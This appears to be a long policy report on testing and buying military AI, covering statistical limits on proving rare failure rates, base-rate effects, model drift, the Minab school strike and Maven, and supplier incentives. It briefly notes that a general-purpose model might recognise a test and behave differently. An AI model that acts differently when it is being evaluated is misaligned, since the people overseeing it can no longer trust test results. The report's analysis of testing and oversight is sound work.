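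DSIT considered process certification and accreditation premature. Technical standards are still developing, and certifying a method now might suggest a consensus that doesn't exist and discourage testers from updating the method. Of the three, accreditation would help a defence buyer most against conflicts of interest, because it checks whether a company can work impartially as well as competently. A qualified individual can still work for a company that depends on the supplier's fees.

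UKAS is developing accreditation for bodies that certify AI management systems. Such a certificate would show that a supplier manages its AI work in an orderly way, but not how many vehicles its detector misses. DSIT also left certifying AI products out of the roadmap, so the brigade can't expect it to produce a list of approved detectors.

Commercial secrecy is another obstacle. DSIT suggests secure environments where testers can examine a system without exposing trade secrets, and shared guidelines on what information to provide. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

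### Combining speed with independent checks

Goussac and Boulanin argue that governments can buy AI both quickly and responsibly. They see purchasing reform as a chance to build checks into a faster process, but only if governments meet three conditions. Officials must question whether they need the AI system at all. The state must be able to test suppliers' claims independently, with its own experts or outside testers it trusts. Responsibility for each decision must also remain clear as the system changes.

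The second condition is the hardest to reconcile with the Pentagon's cuts. Goussac and Boulanin stress that asking a supplier for assurances is different from checking those assurances. Their proposal allows a government to have a smaller test office if trusted outside testers take over the work, but the UK roadmap suggests that the market for such testers is not yet ready.

Some independent tests are quick, such as the two weeks of flights in the first Gauntlet. The brigade could also retest its patrol-report model within the 30-day limit for new models. Checking the 500 summaries at ten minutes each would take about 83 hours, or roughly a week for two officers. The limit is harder to meet for tests that depend on the weather, a large exercise or a long search for unusual failures.

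GAO had recommended a similar combination in December 2025, with testers joining programmes early, testing repeatedly during development and continuing to collect feedback from users. The department fully accepted 7 of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted 5 and rejected 1, but Warren and Norcross wrote in August 2026 that it had not yet addressed any of them.

Goussac and Boulanin do not show that any programme has met all three conditions and still delivered quickly. They acknowledge that public documents do not resolve the tension between speed and thorough review in the United States. They explain how a government could combine the two, but not how much time this would save.

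### What evidence would justify replacing earlier tests

Measuring a system in use can replace an earlier test only if users notice faults, suppliers fix them quickly and the harm in the meantime is tolerable. Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 flights. If several brigades make a total of 50 flights a day, it will occur about every 20 days. If operators recognise only one occurrence in ten, they will take about 200 days to find it, and it will have happened about ten times by then. Ten occurrences may be acceptable if the fault freezes a screen, but not if it marks an ambulance as an armoured carrier.

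A defence ministry could check this argument against its own records by listing the serious faults that testers found in past systems, then estimating how soon users would have noticed each one and what harm it would have caused. If users would have found nearly all of them within weeks and without injury, the longer tests added little. The tests worth keeping would be those that caught faults users would have missed or found only after an accident.

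A trial would give stronger evidence. The ministry could randomly assign its low-risk AI tools to either a short test or a full one before fielding them. Independent reviewers would then count serious faults in both groups over the first year of use, including faults that users had not reported. Similar counts would support shorter tests for low-risk tools, but not for weapons.

Auditors could also use the Pentagon's cuts to make a rough comparison. They could compare the faults in service of programmes that lost oversight because the test office decided they no longer needed it with those of programmes that stayed under oversight. The office probably released the programmes it considered safest, so the auditors would have to match programmes by risk and complexity. If the released programmes still had more serious faults, that would be strong evidence against the cut.

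## How much testing a claim about rare failures needs

A short test will expose a detector that misses one vehicle in five, but probably not a mistake that happens once in 10,000 flights, even if that mistake could kill someone. People who use the measures described so far disagree about whether testing can estimate the probability of such rare failures. Risk managers need a probability for every risk score, but Britain's military aviation regulator rejects such numbers for software.

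Suppose the supplier adds labels to the brigade's detector so it can tell ambulances from armoured carriers. The dangerous failure is labelling an ambulance as an armoured carrier. In each trial, the drone flies past one ambulance and testers check the label.

### The zero-failure rule

If the detector mislabels an ambulance with probability *p*, it gets *n* independent trials all right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* trials without an error, testers want the highest *p* that could plausibly have produced that result. By convention, they use the 95% upper confidence limit, the value of *p* at which an error-free run would have had only a 5% chance, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

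After 40 clean trials, the limit is 7.2%, so the 40 trials in the earlier example, in which a language model showed no suspicion, could not rule out a misbehaviour rate of 7%. Ruling out lower rates takes far more trials.

| Claimed maximum error rate | Clean trials needed | Time at 20 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 3 days |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 150 days |
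| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 4 years |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 410 years |

Fifty-nine clean trials would thus be enough for the UK toolkit's lowest likelihood band, while the US military's "improbable" would take about three million.

A single failure raises the number of trials needed for the 1% claim from 299 to 473, because testers must now run enough trials that a system with a 1% failure rate would have only a 5% chance of failing once or not at all. A second failure raises the number to 628.

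The 95% means that if the detector's true error rate were above the limit, an error-free run of that length would occur at most 5% of the time, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the error rate is below the limit, but that chance also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.

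The rule can also fail suppliers whose detectors meet the requirement. A detector that mislabels one ambulance in 200 has half the error rate that a 1% requirement allows, but it would have only about a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without an error. For a 95% chance of passing, a detector would need an error rate of no more than about one in 5,800. Allowing one error in 473 trials raises the one-in-200 detector's chance of passing to about 32%, but adds eight or nine days of flying.

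### What counts as a trial

The rule is valid only if the trials are independent, come from the conditions of real use and all involve the same system.

Images from the same video are often not independent trials. A camera system that processes ten images a second produces 300 images of an ambulance in half a minute, but if the light is good in the first image, it is good in nearly all of them. The flight is therefore closer to one trial than to 300, so it can't support the 1% claim on its own.

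Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study the same problem in software that monitors a self-driving car. They consider trials approximately independent at best, and calculate how much confidence an assessor who is unsure of that independence could justify in the worst case. As trials without a failure accumulated, that confidence rose at first and then fell towards zero. A very long run without failures might only mean that conditions had stayed easy. The brigade would therefore learn more from 299 flights spread over different days, places and sun angles than from thousands on one clear morning.

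The mix of conditions in the trials must also match real use. If one ambulance in ten will be muddy, about one trial in ten should use a muddy ambulance. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a program's reliability is defined only for a given environment, and that the same operating system can be much less reliable at one site than at another.

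The assumption that machine learning most often breaks is that the system stays the same. The Department of Defense warns that every retraining changes a model's performance, and that developers generally cannot predict how or by how much. The problem existed before AI. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a repair to ordinary software can introduce a new fault of any severity, and that running the program for a long time again seemed to be the only way to gain confidence in the repair.

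An update can therefore reset the trial count to zero. If the supplier replaces the model every six weeks and the brigade runs 20 trials a day, each version gets 840 trials. Even if all of them are error-free, the limit is about one error in 280. On this schedule, the brigade could test for ten years without ever being able to support a claim of one error in 1,000 for the version it was flying.

### The limits that engineers found in 1993

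Two papers from 1993 show that the problem applies to software in general, not just AI. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who has no prior opinion of a program and watches it run without failing. If the failure rate is constant, the chance that a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). The chance that it will run for the same length of time again is therefore one half. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of 9,000 more is 10%. To give the program an even chance of running for another billion hours, the observer would first have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

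Requirements this strict can be reasonable for a large fleet. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that at one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours, a fleet of 1,000 airliners would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy of the system would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail once. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years.

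Fixing faults during testing does not save enough time. Littlewood and Strigini analysed tests of a command and control system in which engineers repaired each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the system less. Butler and Finelli of NASA projected this kind of improvement for six experimental programs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, the last fault that engineers had to remove would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, depending on the program.

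They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly. If a system handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could reach the one-in-a-billion level in 16 days. This doesn't help with a detector that examines ten images a second, but it is relevant to the brigade's patrol-report model, which might summarise 30,000 old reports overnight. Somebody would still have to check whether each summary was right, and at ten minutes each, the 29,956 summaries needed to claim a failure rate of one in 10,000 would take nearly 5,000 hours.

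In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini deny having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, though later writers often credit them with one. They say the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. They also describe colleagues who oppose assigning any failure probability to design faults because they think it wastes money and tempts engineers to deceive themselves. Littlewood and Strigini answer that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone calculates it, and that it is useful to learn from a calculation that the grounds for confidence are weak. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way. The dispute is therefore mostly about modest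 claims, since nobody in it thinks a test alone can confirm a failure rate of one in a billion.

### Counting earlier evidence

Testers usually start with some opinion, perhaps based on results from similar detectors or a proof that part of the design works. Bayesian methods combine such evidence with the trial results, but they normally require the assessor to say how probable every possible error rate is. When the trials produce few failures or none, the answer depends heavily on those starting probabilities, which the assessor may have chosen for mathematical convenience.

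Conservative Bayesian methods need only a partial statement of the assessor's starting beliefs. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, an assessor might say only, "I am 90% confident that the error rate is no more than one in 1,000." Many sets of starting probabilities fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

For the ambulance test, the brigade wants 95% confidence that the error rate is no more than 1%. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is just above 1%. After *n* clean trials, the confidence is:

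0.9 × 0.999ⁿ ÷ (0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ)

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence in the claim reaches 95% after 83 trials without a failure, compared with 299 under the zero-failure rule. Starting at 50% confidence, the assessor needs 326 trials, and at 10%, 569. The saving in trials is justified only if the starting figure is. If the assessor claimed 90% when the evidence supported only 50%, the correct confidence after 83 clean trials would be about 68%.

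The starting figure can be hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for estimating it from a developer's track record. If all *n* earlier projects met their target, and the assessor began with no opinion, the chance that the next one will is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes would give the 90%. But each of those eight detectors would have needed 2,995 trials without a failure to support a rate of one in 1,000, and engineers have no accepted measure of whether a ninth is similar enough to the others for their record to apply. Zhao and colleagues suggest a more practical basis for the starting figure, a simple safety subsystem that does not use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

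The amount of testing a self-driving car needs depends heavily on prior confidence in its safety. Under the classical rule, the car must drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that it causes such accidents no more often than human drivers did in 2013. The requirement falls to 69 million miles with 90% prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human, and rises to 476 million if that prior confidence is only 10%.

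The assessor can also use the method to carry evidence across an update, given good reason to think that the new version is no worse. If the old version has already driven the 69 million miles and the assessor is certain that the update did no harm, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. A supplier's general assurance that retraining "should only improve" the detector is therefore worth very little as evidence.

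Records of past failures also need to show whether the classifier missed something or raised a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who logs only that it failed can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. In one of their cases, an assessor who ignored the type of failure could regain 95% confidence after more failure-free trials, but one who took the type into account could not, however many trials followed. The second assessor's confidence might have depended on the possibility that the classifier never made that type of error, which a single failure had disproved.

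### Getting more from fewer trials

Simulation is the most obvious way to get more trials. By 2020 the self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Relying on simulated trials adds the assumption that the simulator reproduces whatever makes the real system fail. Suppose one real flight in 500 meets a kind of glare that always causes a wrong label, and the simulator doesn't include that glare. A million simulated flights without an error would put the upper limit on the error rate at three in a million, when the true rate was at least 2,000 in a million.

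The Department of Defense considers this danger greater for machine learning, because a model may react to features of an image that people would ignore. It recommends running the actual software on the intended processor, since any substitute may miss important failures. Testers can then use real flights to check the simulator at a sample of points, especially the difficult ones, but the flights will cover only a small part of what it can generate. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that cheap computing has left less reason to doubt the number of trials and more reason to doubt the equipment that runs them and the program that marks the answers.

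Testers can also concentrate on hard cases and then weight the results by how common those cases are. Suppose low sun occurs on one flight in 100. If 299 trials in low sun produce no errors, the error rate there is at most 1%, so low sun adds at most one error in 10,000 flights to the overall rate. Getting the same assurance about low sun from ordinary flights would take almost 30,000 of them. This calculation depends on knowing how often low sun occurs. If the true share is 5%, low sun could add up to five errors in 10,000 flights. The calculation also leaves out the other 99 flights in 100, which the brigade can ignore only if it has good reason to think that the detector makes no such mistakes in normal light.

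Stress tests assume that a system which copes with severe conditions will also cope with mild ones. This is often reasonable for a bridge, because more weight means more strain. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software usually fails on particular combinations of inputs rather than at high levels of one factor. They regard stress testing as a way to find faults rather than to estimate how often failures will occur. A detector that reads labels correctly in thick fog might still fail in thin mist with the sun behind it.

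Limiting what the system may do is often more effective, because the AI then needs less testing. Littlewood and Strigini mention a UK nuclear guideline under which plant designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed more safety had to add separate protection. The brigade could require an operator to check every label before anyone acts on it. If 299 trials show that the detector makes at most one error in 100, and another 299 show that the operator misses at most one wrong label in 100, multiplying the two limits gives at most one uncaught error in 10,000, with at least 90% confidence, after only 598 trials.

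The multiplication assumes that the detector and the operator fail independently. If mud on the red cross misleads them both, the combined rate could be as high as one in 100. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, show how much can depend on this assumption. In their example, three versions of a program vote on an answer once a second, and each version is wrong once in a million times. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. Otherwise, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100.

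The brigade can avoid assuming independence by testing operators only on pictures that the detector has mislabelled. This measures the share of the detector's actual errors that operators miss. Such pictures are rare, so testers would have to search for them or create them, and then assume that the errors in them resemble those that will occur in service.

### What to write into a requirement

The Department of Defense now expects testers to check whether a requirement can be tested in principle and whether the testing is affordable. It also advises caution with comparisons such as "detects targets as well as humans", because it is unclear whether the standard is an average operator or the best one.

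For the ambulance labels, the brigade could write that a named version of the detector, in open country by day, must be shown with 95% confidence to mislabel no more than 1% of ambulances as armoured carriers. It should state how it will choose the flights, who will judge the labels, and whether passing requires no errors in 299 trials or at most one in 473. It has to choose between these rules before the test starts, because if a supplier that makes one error in 299 trials may continue to 473, the chance of passing a detector with a true error rate of 1% rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

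A requirement of one in 1,000 is feasible if the trials are cheap and the supplier can keep the model unchanged for the 150 days of testing. For one in 10,000, the brigade would probably need simulation, weighted hard cases or prior evidence, and the contract should list the assumptions these rely on.

No affordable trial could confirm a rate of one in a million per flying hour, the level that UK military aircraft once had to meet for technical failures. Confirming it would take about three million hours without a failure, or 340 years of continuous flight by one drone. The brigade can still give the supplier that figure as a design target, but it would not work as a condition of acceptance, because nobody could show that the detector had met it.

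Littlewood and Strigini see three honest choices in such a case: use the system with limited confidence in its safety, don't use it, or set a less demanding requirement at first and treat that as a political decision about acceptable risk. If the brigade wants the labels, it could keep the rule that operators identify every vehicle by eye. The approving official would then accept the remaining risk, knowing that the trials support no claim stricter than one wrong label in 100.

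## Whether test results predict performance in service

Even with unlimited trials, a test measures performance on the mix of cases in the test. The mix in service is often different, and targets may be much rarer. The table shows the results when a detector with a 95% hit rate and a 2% false alarm rate examines 100,000 images.

| Images that contain a target | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
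|---|---|---|---|
| One in 2 | 47,500 | 1,000 | 98% |
| One in 100 | 950 | 1,980 | 32% |
| One in 1,000 | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |

In the last row, an operator has to dismiss 21 false alarms for every correct one. Testers have good reason to include many targets, because if only one image in 1,000 contained a target, they would need 200,000 images to get 200 targets. A supplier who quotes 98% precision may therefore be honestly reporting a test result that is useless for predicting precision in service. The buyer can calculate a more realistic figure by asking for the hit rate and false alarm rate separately and applying its own estimate of how common targets are. At one target per 1,000 images, the supplier would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2% to just under 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct.

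This correction works only if the hit rate and false alarm rate stay the same outside the test. A general-purpose model might recognise a test and behave differently, and military results show that accuracy can also fall a long way when conditions change.

### Accuracy when conditions change

In 2021 the US Air Force tested an experimental program for recognising missiles, which Major General Daniel Simpson described in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. It was right only about 25% of the time, but its stated confidence was 90%.

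Simpson gave round numbers in a talk and did not give a sample size. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result doesn't show which change mattered most. Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on such programs. The Department of Defense's 2024 testing manual now requires unfamiliar examples in every test set, which should expose this kind of failure before a system is fielded.

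The best-known comparison between AI and people concerns Maven, the Pentagon's main AI programme for analysing imagery. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are cited in the Air Force Times version of *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

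An overall figure like 60% depends on how much bad weather the test contained. If a fifth of the images showed bad weather and Maven got 30% of those right, it must have got 67.5% of the others right. In a winter campaign with bad weather in half the images, the same software's overall accuracy would then be about 49%. Analysts probably do worse in snow too, so the gap between them and Maven could be wider or narrower than the overall 24 points. Speed also matters, because software that examines many more images may find more targets in total despite being less accurate on each. The figures are at least two years old and cover only object recognition, which is one part of what the current platform does.

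In a 2025 Air Force exercise, AI tools proposed more courses of action, and did so faster, but some would not have worked. An officer told Breaking Defense (2025) that the errors were subtle rather than blatant. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives the example of choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. The officer expected later versions to make fewer errors.

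A lower error rate might not reduce the number of errors that get past reviewers if the remaining errors are harder to notice. Suppose an old tool produces 30 flawed plans in every 100, and reviewers catch 28 because the flaws are obvious. A new tool produces only 10, but the flaws are subtle and reviewers catch 6. Four flawed plans now get past the reviewers instead of two, even though the new tool is wrong a third as often.

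The 2026 war in Iran has involved far more use of AI than any exercise, but the public figures mostly count strikes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours using Maven, and 13,000 within a month. Calculating an error rate would also require a count of mistakes.

Reports of single incidents show that an error can happen, but not how often. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, mentions a special operations analyst whose chatbot wrongly stated that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Estimating the rate of such errors would also require knowing how many times analysts had asked chatbots similar questions.

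### The strike on the school in Minab

Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Counts of the dead range from 156 to the Iranian government's figure of at least 175, and about 120 of those killed were children.

Several lines of evidence indicate that the United States hit the school because its records were out of date. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary US investigation had found American forces responsible. Officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had used old Defense Intelligence Agency data to create the target coordinates. The school building had once been part of the military base next door. Torpey, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that satellite images showed new walls and separate entrances by 2017 and playground markings by 2018, but US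 databases still listed the site as military.

A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). That would rule out a stray missile. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in March that he believed Iran was responsible.

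The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. A senior US official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that, according to the mission, US forces relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not adequately verify it. This differs from the account involving an old database entry, although both could be true.

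AI's role is the most disputed point. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform. Staff had entered the site in Maven with other candidate targets, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag old or contradictory records, though it is unclear why.

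Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says there is no evidence that it was. A spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) offers some support. In it, former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed the people who had built the target list over many years. They said the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets rather than fixed sites already on a list.

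The two accounts are compatible. Maven could have worked as its contract required while its users assumed it was making a check that nobody had asked Palantir to include. However, the evidence that users relied too much on Maven comes from unnamed officials, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

Public records of AI incidents can make an incident's cause look more certain than it is. OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an entry in an online incident monitor, states as fact that Maven's recommendations contributed to the attack, although this is disputed. The summary is marked as AI-generated. A buyer who compared suppliers by counting such entries would be including incidents to which a supplier's system may not have contributed.

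### What could have caught the outdated record

A measure of how well Maven recognises objects would not have prevented this mistake, because the site already had a wrong label. Other measures might have helped.

| Measure | Whether it could have caught the error |
|---|---|
| Hit rate and false alarm rate on images | No, unless the system also compared the image with the existing label |
| Confidence in the recommendation | No, if the system took the record as true |
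| Age of the newest image that someone checked against each record | Yes, if old records were blocked until someone looked again |
| Disagreement with public maps and websites | Probably, since the school had a website and appeared on Google Maps |
| Share of planted outdated records that staff and software catch | Probably, if the test included buildings that had changed use |
| Time for an analyst's correction to reach the targeting database | Yes, because one analyst had recorded changes at the site in 2019 |

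The planted records would test people and software together. Testers could take real sites that had changed use, restore the old entries in a copy of the database, and count how many reached the final target list. If the process caught all of 59 planted records, that would support a claim that it misses at most one in 20. That might be inadequate for a large opening attack. If 20 of 1,000 records were outdated and the process missed one in 20 of those, it would leave one wrong target on the list on average. To support a claim that it misses at most one in 200, the process would have to catch all of 598 planted records.

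After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that an automated check was feasible, but it doesn't show that the earlier version broke its specification. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent such harm and so do not get them. A buyer who wants the check has to include both the check and a test for it in the requirement.

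### Drift and how to detect it

The record of the school became wrong because it wasn't updated when the site changed. Drift in a trained model can have a similar cause. For example, an enemy may start carrying ammunition in white vans after the model has learned to ignore them.

Software can easily track image quality and the number of alarms without the correct answers, but this monitoring may miss a severe loss of performance. Suppose the detector from the opening table examines 10,000 images a day and one in 1,000 contains a target. It will raise about 209 alarms a day, and that number will typically vary by about 14 either way by chance. If the hit rate halves, the detector will raise only about five fewer alarms a day. The brigade could lose half its detections for weeks before the drop in alarms became clear.

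Tracking the model's confidence has a similar weakness. In the 2021 experiment, an alarm set to go off when confidence fell below 80% would not have gone off, even though three in four answers were wrong.

Measuring drift reliably therefore requires knowing the correct answers. Operators already check the alarms, but those checks measure only precision, the share of alarms that are real. Someone also has to search a random sample of the images that raised no alarm for missed targets, which takes a long time when targets are this rare.

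Planting known targets is often cheaper. The brigade could drive its own lorries past the drone at unannounced times and count how many the detector flagged. If it flagged 86% at acceptance and only 30 of 50 (60%) in a later month, the drop would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The brigade's lorries may not resemble the enemy's latest vehicles, so it should update the test as intelligence comes in.

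### When correct answers arrive late or never

Drift does more harm the longer it goes unnoticed. Suppose 20 vehicles approach the crossing each week and the detector's hit rate falls from 86% to 60%. The detector will miss about five more vehicles a week. If analysts notice the drop after four weeks, it will have missed about 21 extra vehicles, compared with about 135 if they notice after six months.

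The Minab strike shows how long it can take to learn the correct answer in war. Sources told Egypt Independent that analysts almost always review all the relevant imagery and intelligence immediately after a noteworthy strike. That review had not begun by early July, more than four months after the strike. Central Command had also restricted access to interviews that might have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon planned to withhold its findings until after the midterm elections.

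In some cases, nobody ever learns the correct answer. A strike may destroy the evidence of what a building contained, and a vehicle the detector missed may drive away without anyone knowing it was there. The cases with known answers are also a biased sample, because investigators look hardest at incidents that attract attention. An error rate based only on those cases could be much too high, but counting every unexamined case as correct could make it much too low.

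A second opinion can sometimes substitute for knowing the truth, but only if it uses different evidence. Two analysts who consulted the same old database would both have called the school a military site, and their agreement would have looked reassuring. An analyst using recent images and public maps would have been a better check.

If a buyer expects answers to come slowly, it could give each approval an expiry date. The brigade's permission to use the detector might lapse after 60 days unless someone had checked a fresh sample of vehicles, planted or real. This would limit how long the brigade could rely on an old result, though it would not prevent drift.

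### What measures of the model leave out

Some of the most important influences on safety are outside the model. Testers can measure several of them, but rarely with the tests suppliers run.

Tests of people and systems together should measure how far operators rely on the system's output. Testers can mix wrong recommendations with correct ones and compare operators who see the recommendations with operators who work alone. If operators working alone accept 10 unsuitable targets out of 100, and those with the system accept 35, the recommendations have added 25 mistakes. Operators become more alert if they see many errors, so the result will probably be too favourable if one recommendation in five is wrong during the test but only one in 500 is wrong in service. At the service error rate, a test with 100 wrong recommendations would need 50,000 recommendations in total.

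A short questionnaire would cover part of the problem at lower cost. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. To do that, they need to know what the machine has checked. Before fielding a system, the buyer could ask each operator whether it looks for outdated records and compare the answers with the specification. According to Bloomberg's sources, some of Maven's users were mistaken about whether it did.

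Time pressure is also measurable. Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, told MyJoyOnline that prioritising speed and scale leaves very little time to verify targets. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. This figure only illustrates the workload, because much of the review of a fixed target can happen long before a war. Nobody from the military's civilian harm teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

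Testers can repeat the reliance test, allowing operators ten minutes, five minutes and one minute per target, and record how many errors they accept. The buyer can then set a minimum review time and work out how many staff it needs. Reviewing 1,000 targets at ten minutes each takes about 167 hours, so seven people would have to work continuously for a day.

Evaluators can only partly measure who holds authority. A log can record who approved each decision, how long they took and how often they refused. But a refusal rate of zero could mean that the recommendations were excellent or that the approver never checked them. Planting a few clearly unsuitable targets in an exercise would help distinguish the two. It would be much harder to measure whether a junior officer felt free to refuse during a real attack, with a commander waiting.

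No usable measure of lawfulness exists. Whether an attack is lawful depends on what commanders knew, what they could feasibly have checked and what they expected to gain, and lawyers may disagree about all of these. A buyer can count the steps taken, such as the share of targets that a lawyer reviewed. Albergotti reports that military lawyers scrutinise the kind of target list that probably included the Minab site. Legal review of every target would therefore not have shown that the strike was lawful.

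Testers can measure how a system interacts with others only where they know which systems should be connected. The analyst who noticed changes at Minab in 2019 recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Testers could enter a dummy correction in one system and time how long it took to appear in the next. If it never appeared, they would have found the gap without waiting for an accident. An automated replacement for the ageing database is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, so a buyer should run this test on the systems that operators have now.

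Before a system is fielded, testers can estimate harm to people outside the test from exercises and past operations, but with wide uncertainty. After an event, the number of people killed or injured is a usable measure, but only if someone investigates. Even in a case as prominent as Minab, the counts still differ. The number of staff across the US military who might investigate had fallen by about 90% in recent years, to fewer than 20. Lewis considers checking afterwards more important than whether a person or a machine made the decision, because without it a military cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. A buyer who wants casualty counts has to pay for investigators as well as software.

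## What suppliers do when a measure decides the sale

The calculations so far have treated the supplier's system as fixed. But a supplier that knows a measure will decide the sale can change the system to raise its score. Supporters of measurement expect such changes to make the system better, while sceptics expect them to improve only the score. Who is right depends largely on whether the cheapest way to raise the score also improves the system.

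### Paying for one task out of two

Economists studied this problem long before governments bought machine learning. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One example is a plan to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills in the test.

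The supplier of the brigade's drone detector has a similar choice. Suppose its engineers spend *t*₁ days on test accuracy and *t*₂ days on safe failure, such as making the detector warn its operator when a picture is unlike its training data. The brigade can measure accuracy but has no test for safe failure. Leaving out luck, the supplier receives

pay = *b* + *a* × *t*₁

where *b* is a fixed fee and *a* is the bonus that a day of accuracy work earns. The supplier's cost depends only on the total, *t*₁ + *t*₂. Moving one day from safe failure to accuracy therefore costs nothing and raises pay by *a*. If *a* is above zero, the supplier gains by moving every day, and *t*₂ falls to zero. Even a small bonus has this effect.

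With no bonus, the supplier has no reason to prefer one task to the other and can divide its time as the buyer asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so they will do some without a bonus. A supplier might work without a bonus to protect its reputation.

Suppose the supplier will work 100 days for the fixed fee, after which the first extra day costs it £100, the second £200, and so on. The detector's value to the brigade is proportional to *t*₁ × *t*₂, so it is worthless if the supplier neglects either task. With no bonus and the supplier's time split evenly, the value is 50 × 50, or 2,500. With a bonus of £2,000 a day, the supplier works 120 days, all of them on accuracy, and the value is 120 × 0, or zero, even though the brigade has paid for more work.

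Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed fee is better than any bonus proportional to the measure if the unmeasured task is essential and both tasks draw on the same effort in this way. This holds even if the worker doesn't mind risk.

The result is less extreme when the tasks compete only partly. If testers can measure accuracy without error, the best bonus in the model is

*a* = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × *d*

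where *B*₁ is the value to the buyer of a little more accuracy work, *B*₂ is the value of a little more safe-failure work, and *d* is how much safe-failure work each unit of accuracy work displaces. If *B*₁ is 10, *B*₂ is 20 and *d* is 0.5, the best bonus is zero, although the measure is perfect. If accuracy work displaces nothing, the best bonus is 10. If it makes safe-failure work easier, *d* is negative, and at −0.5 the best bonus rises to 20. Collecting pictures in more kinds of weather might have this effect, because the same pictures could improve both the detector and its warnings.

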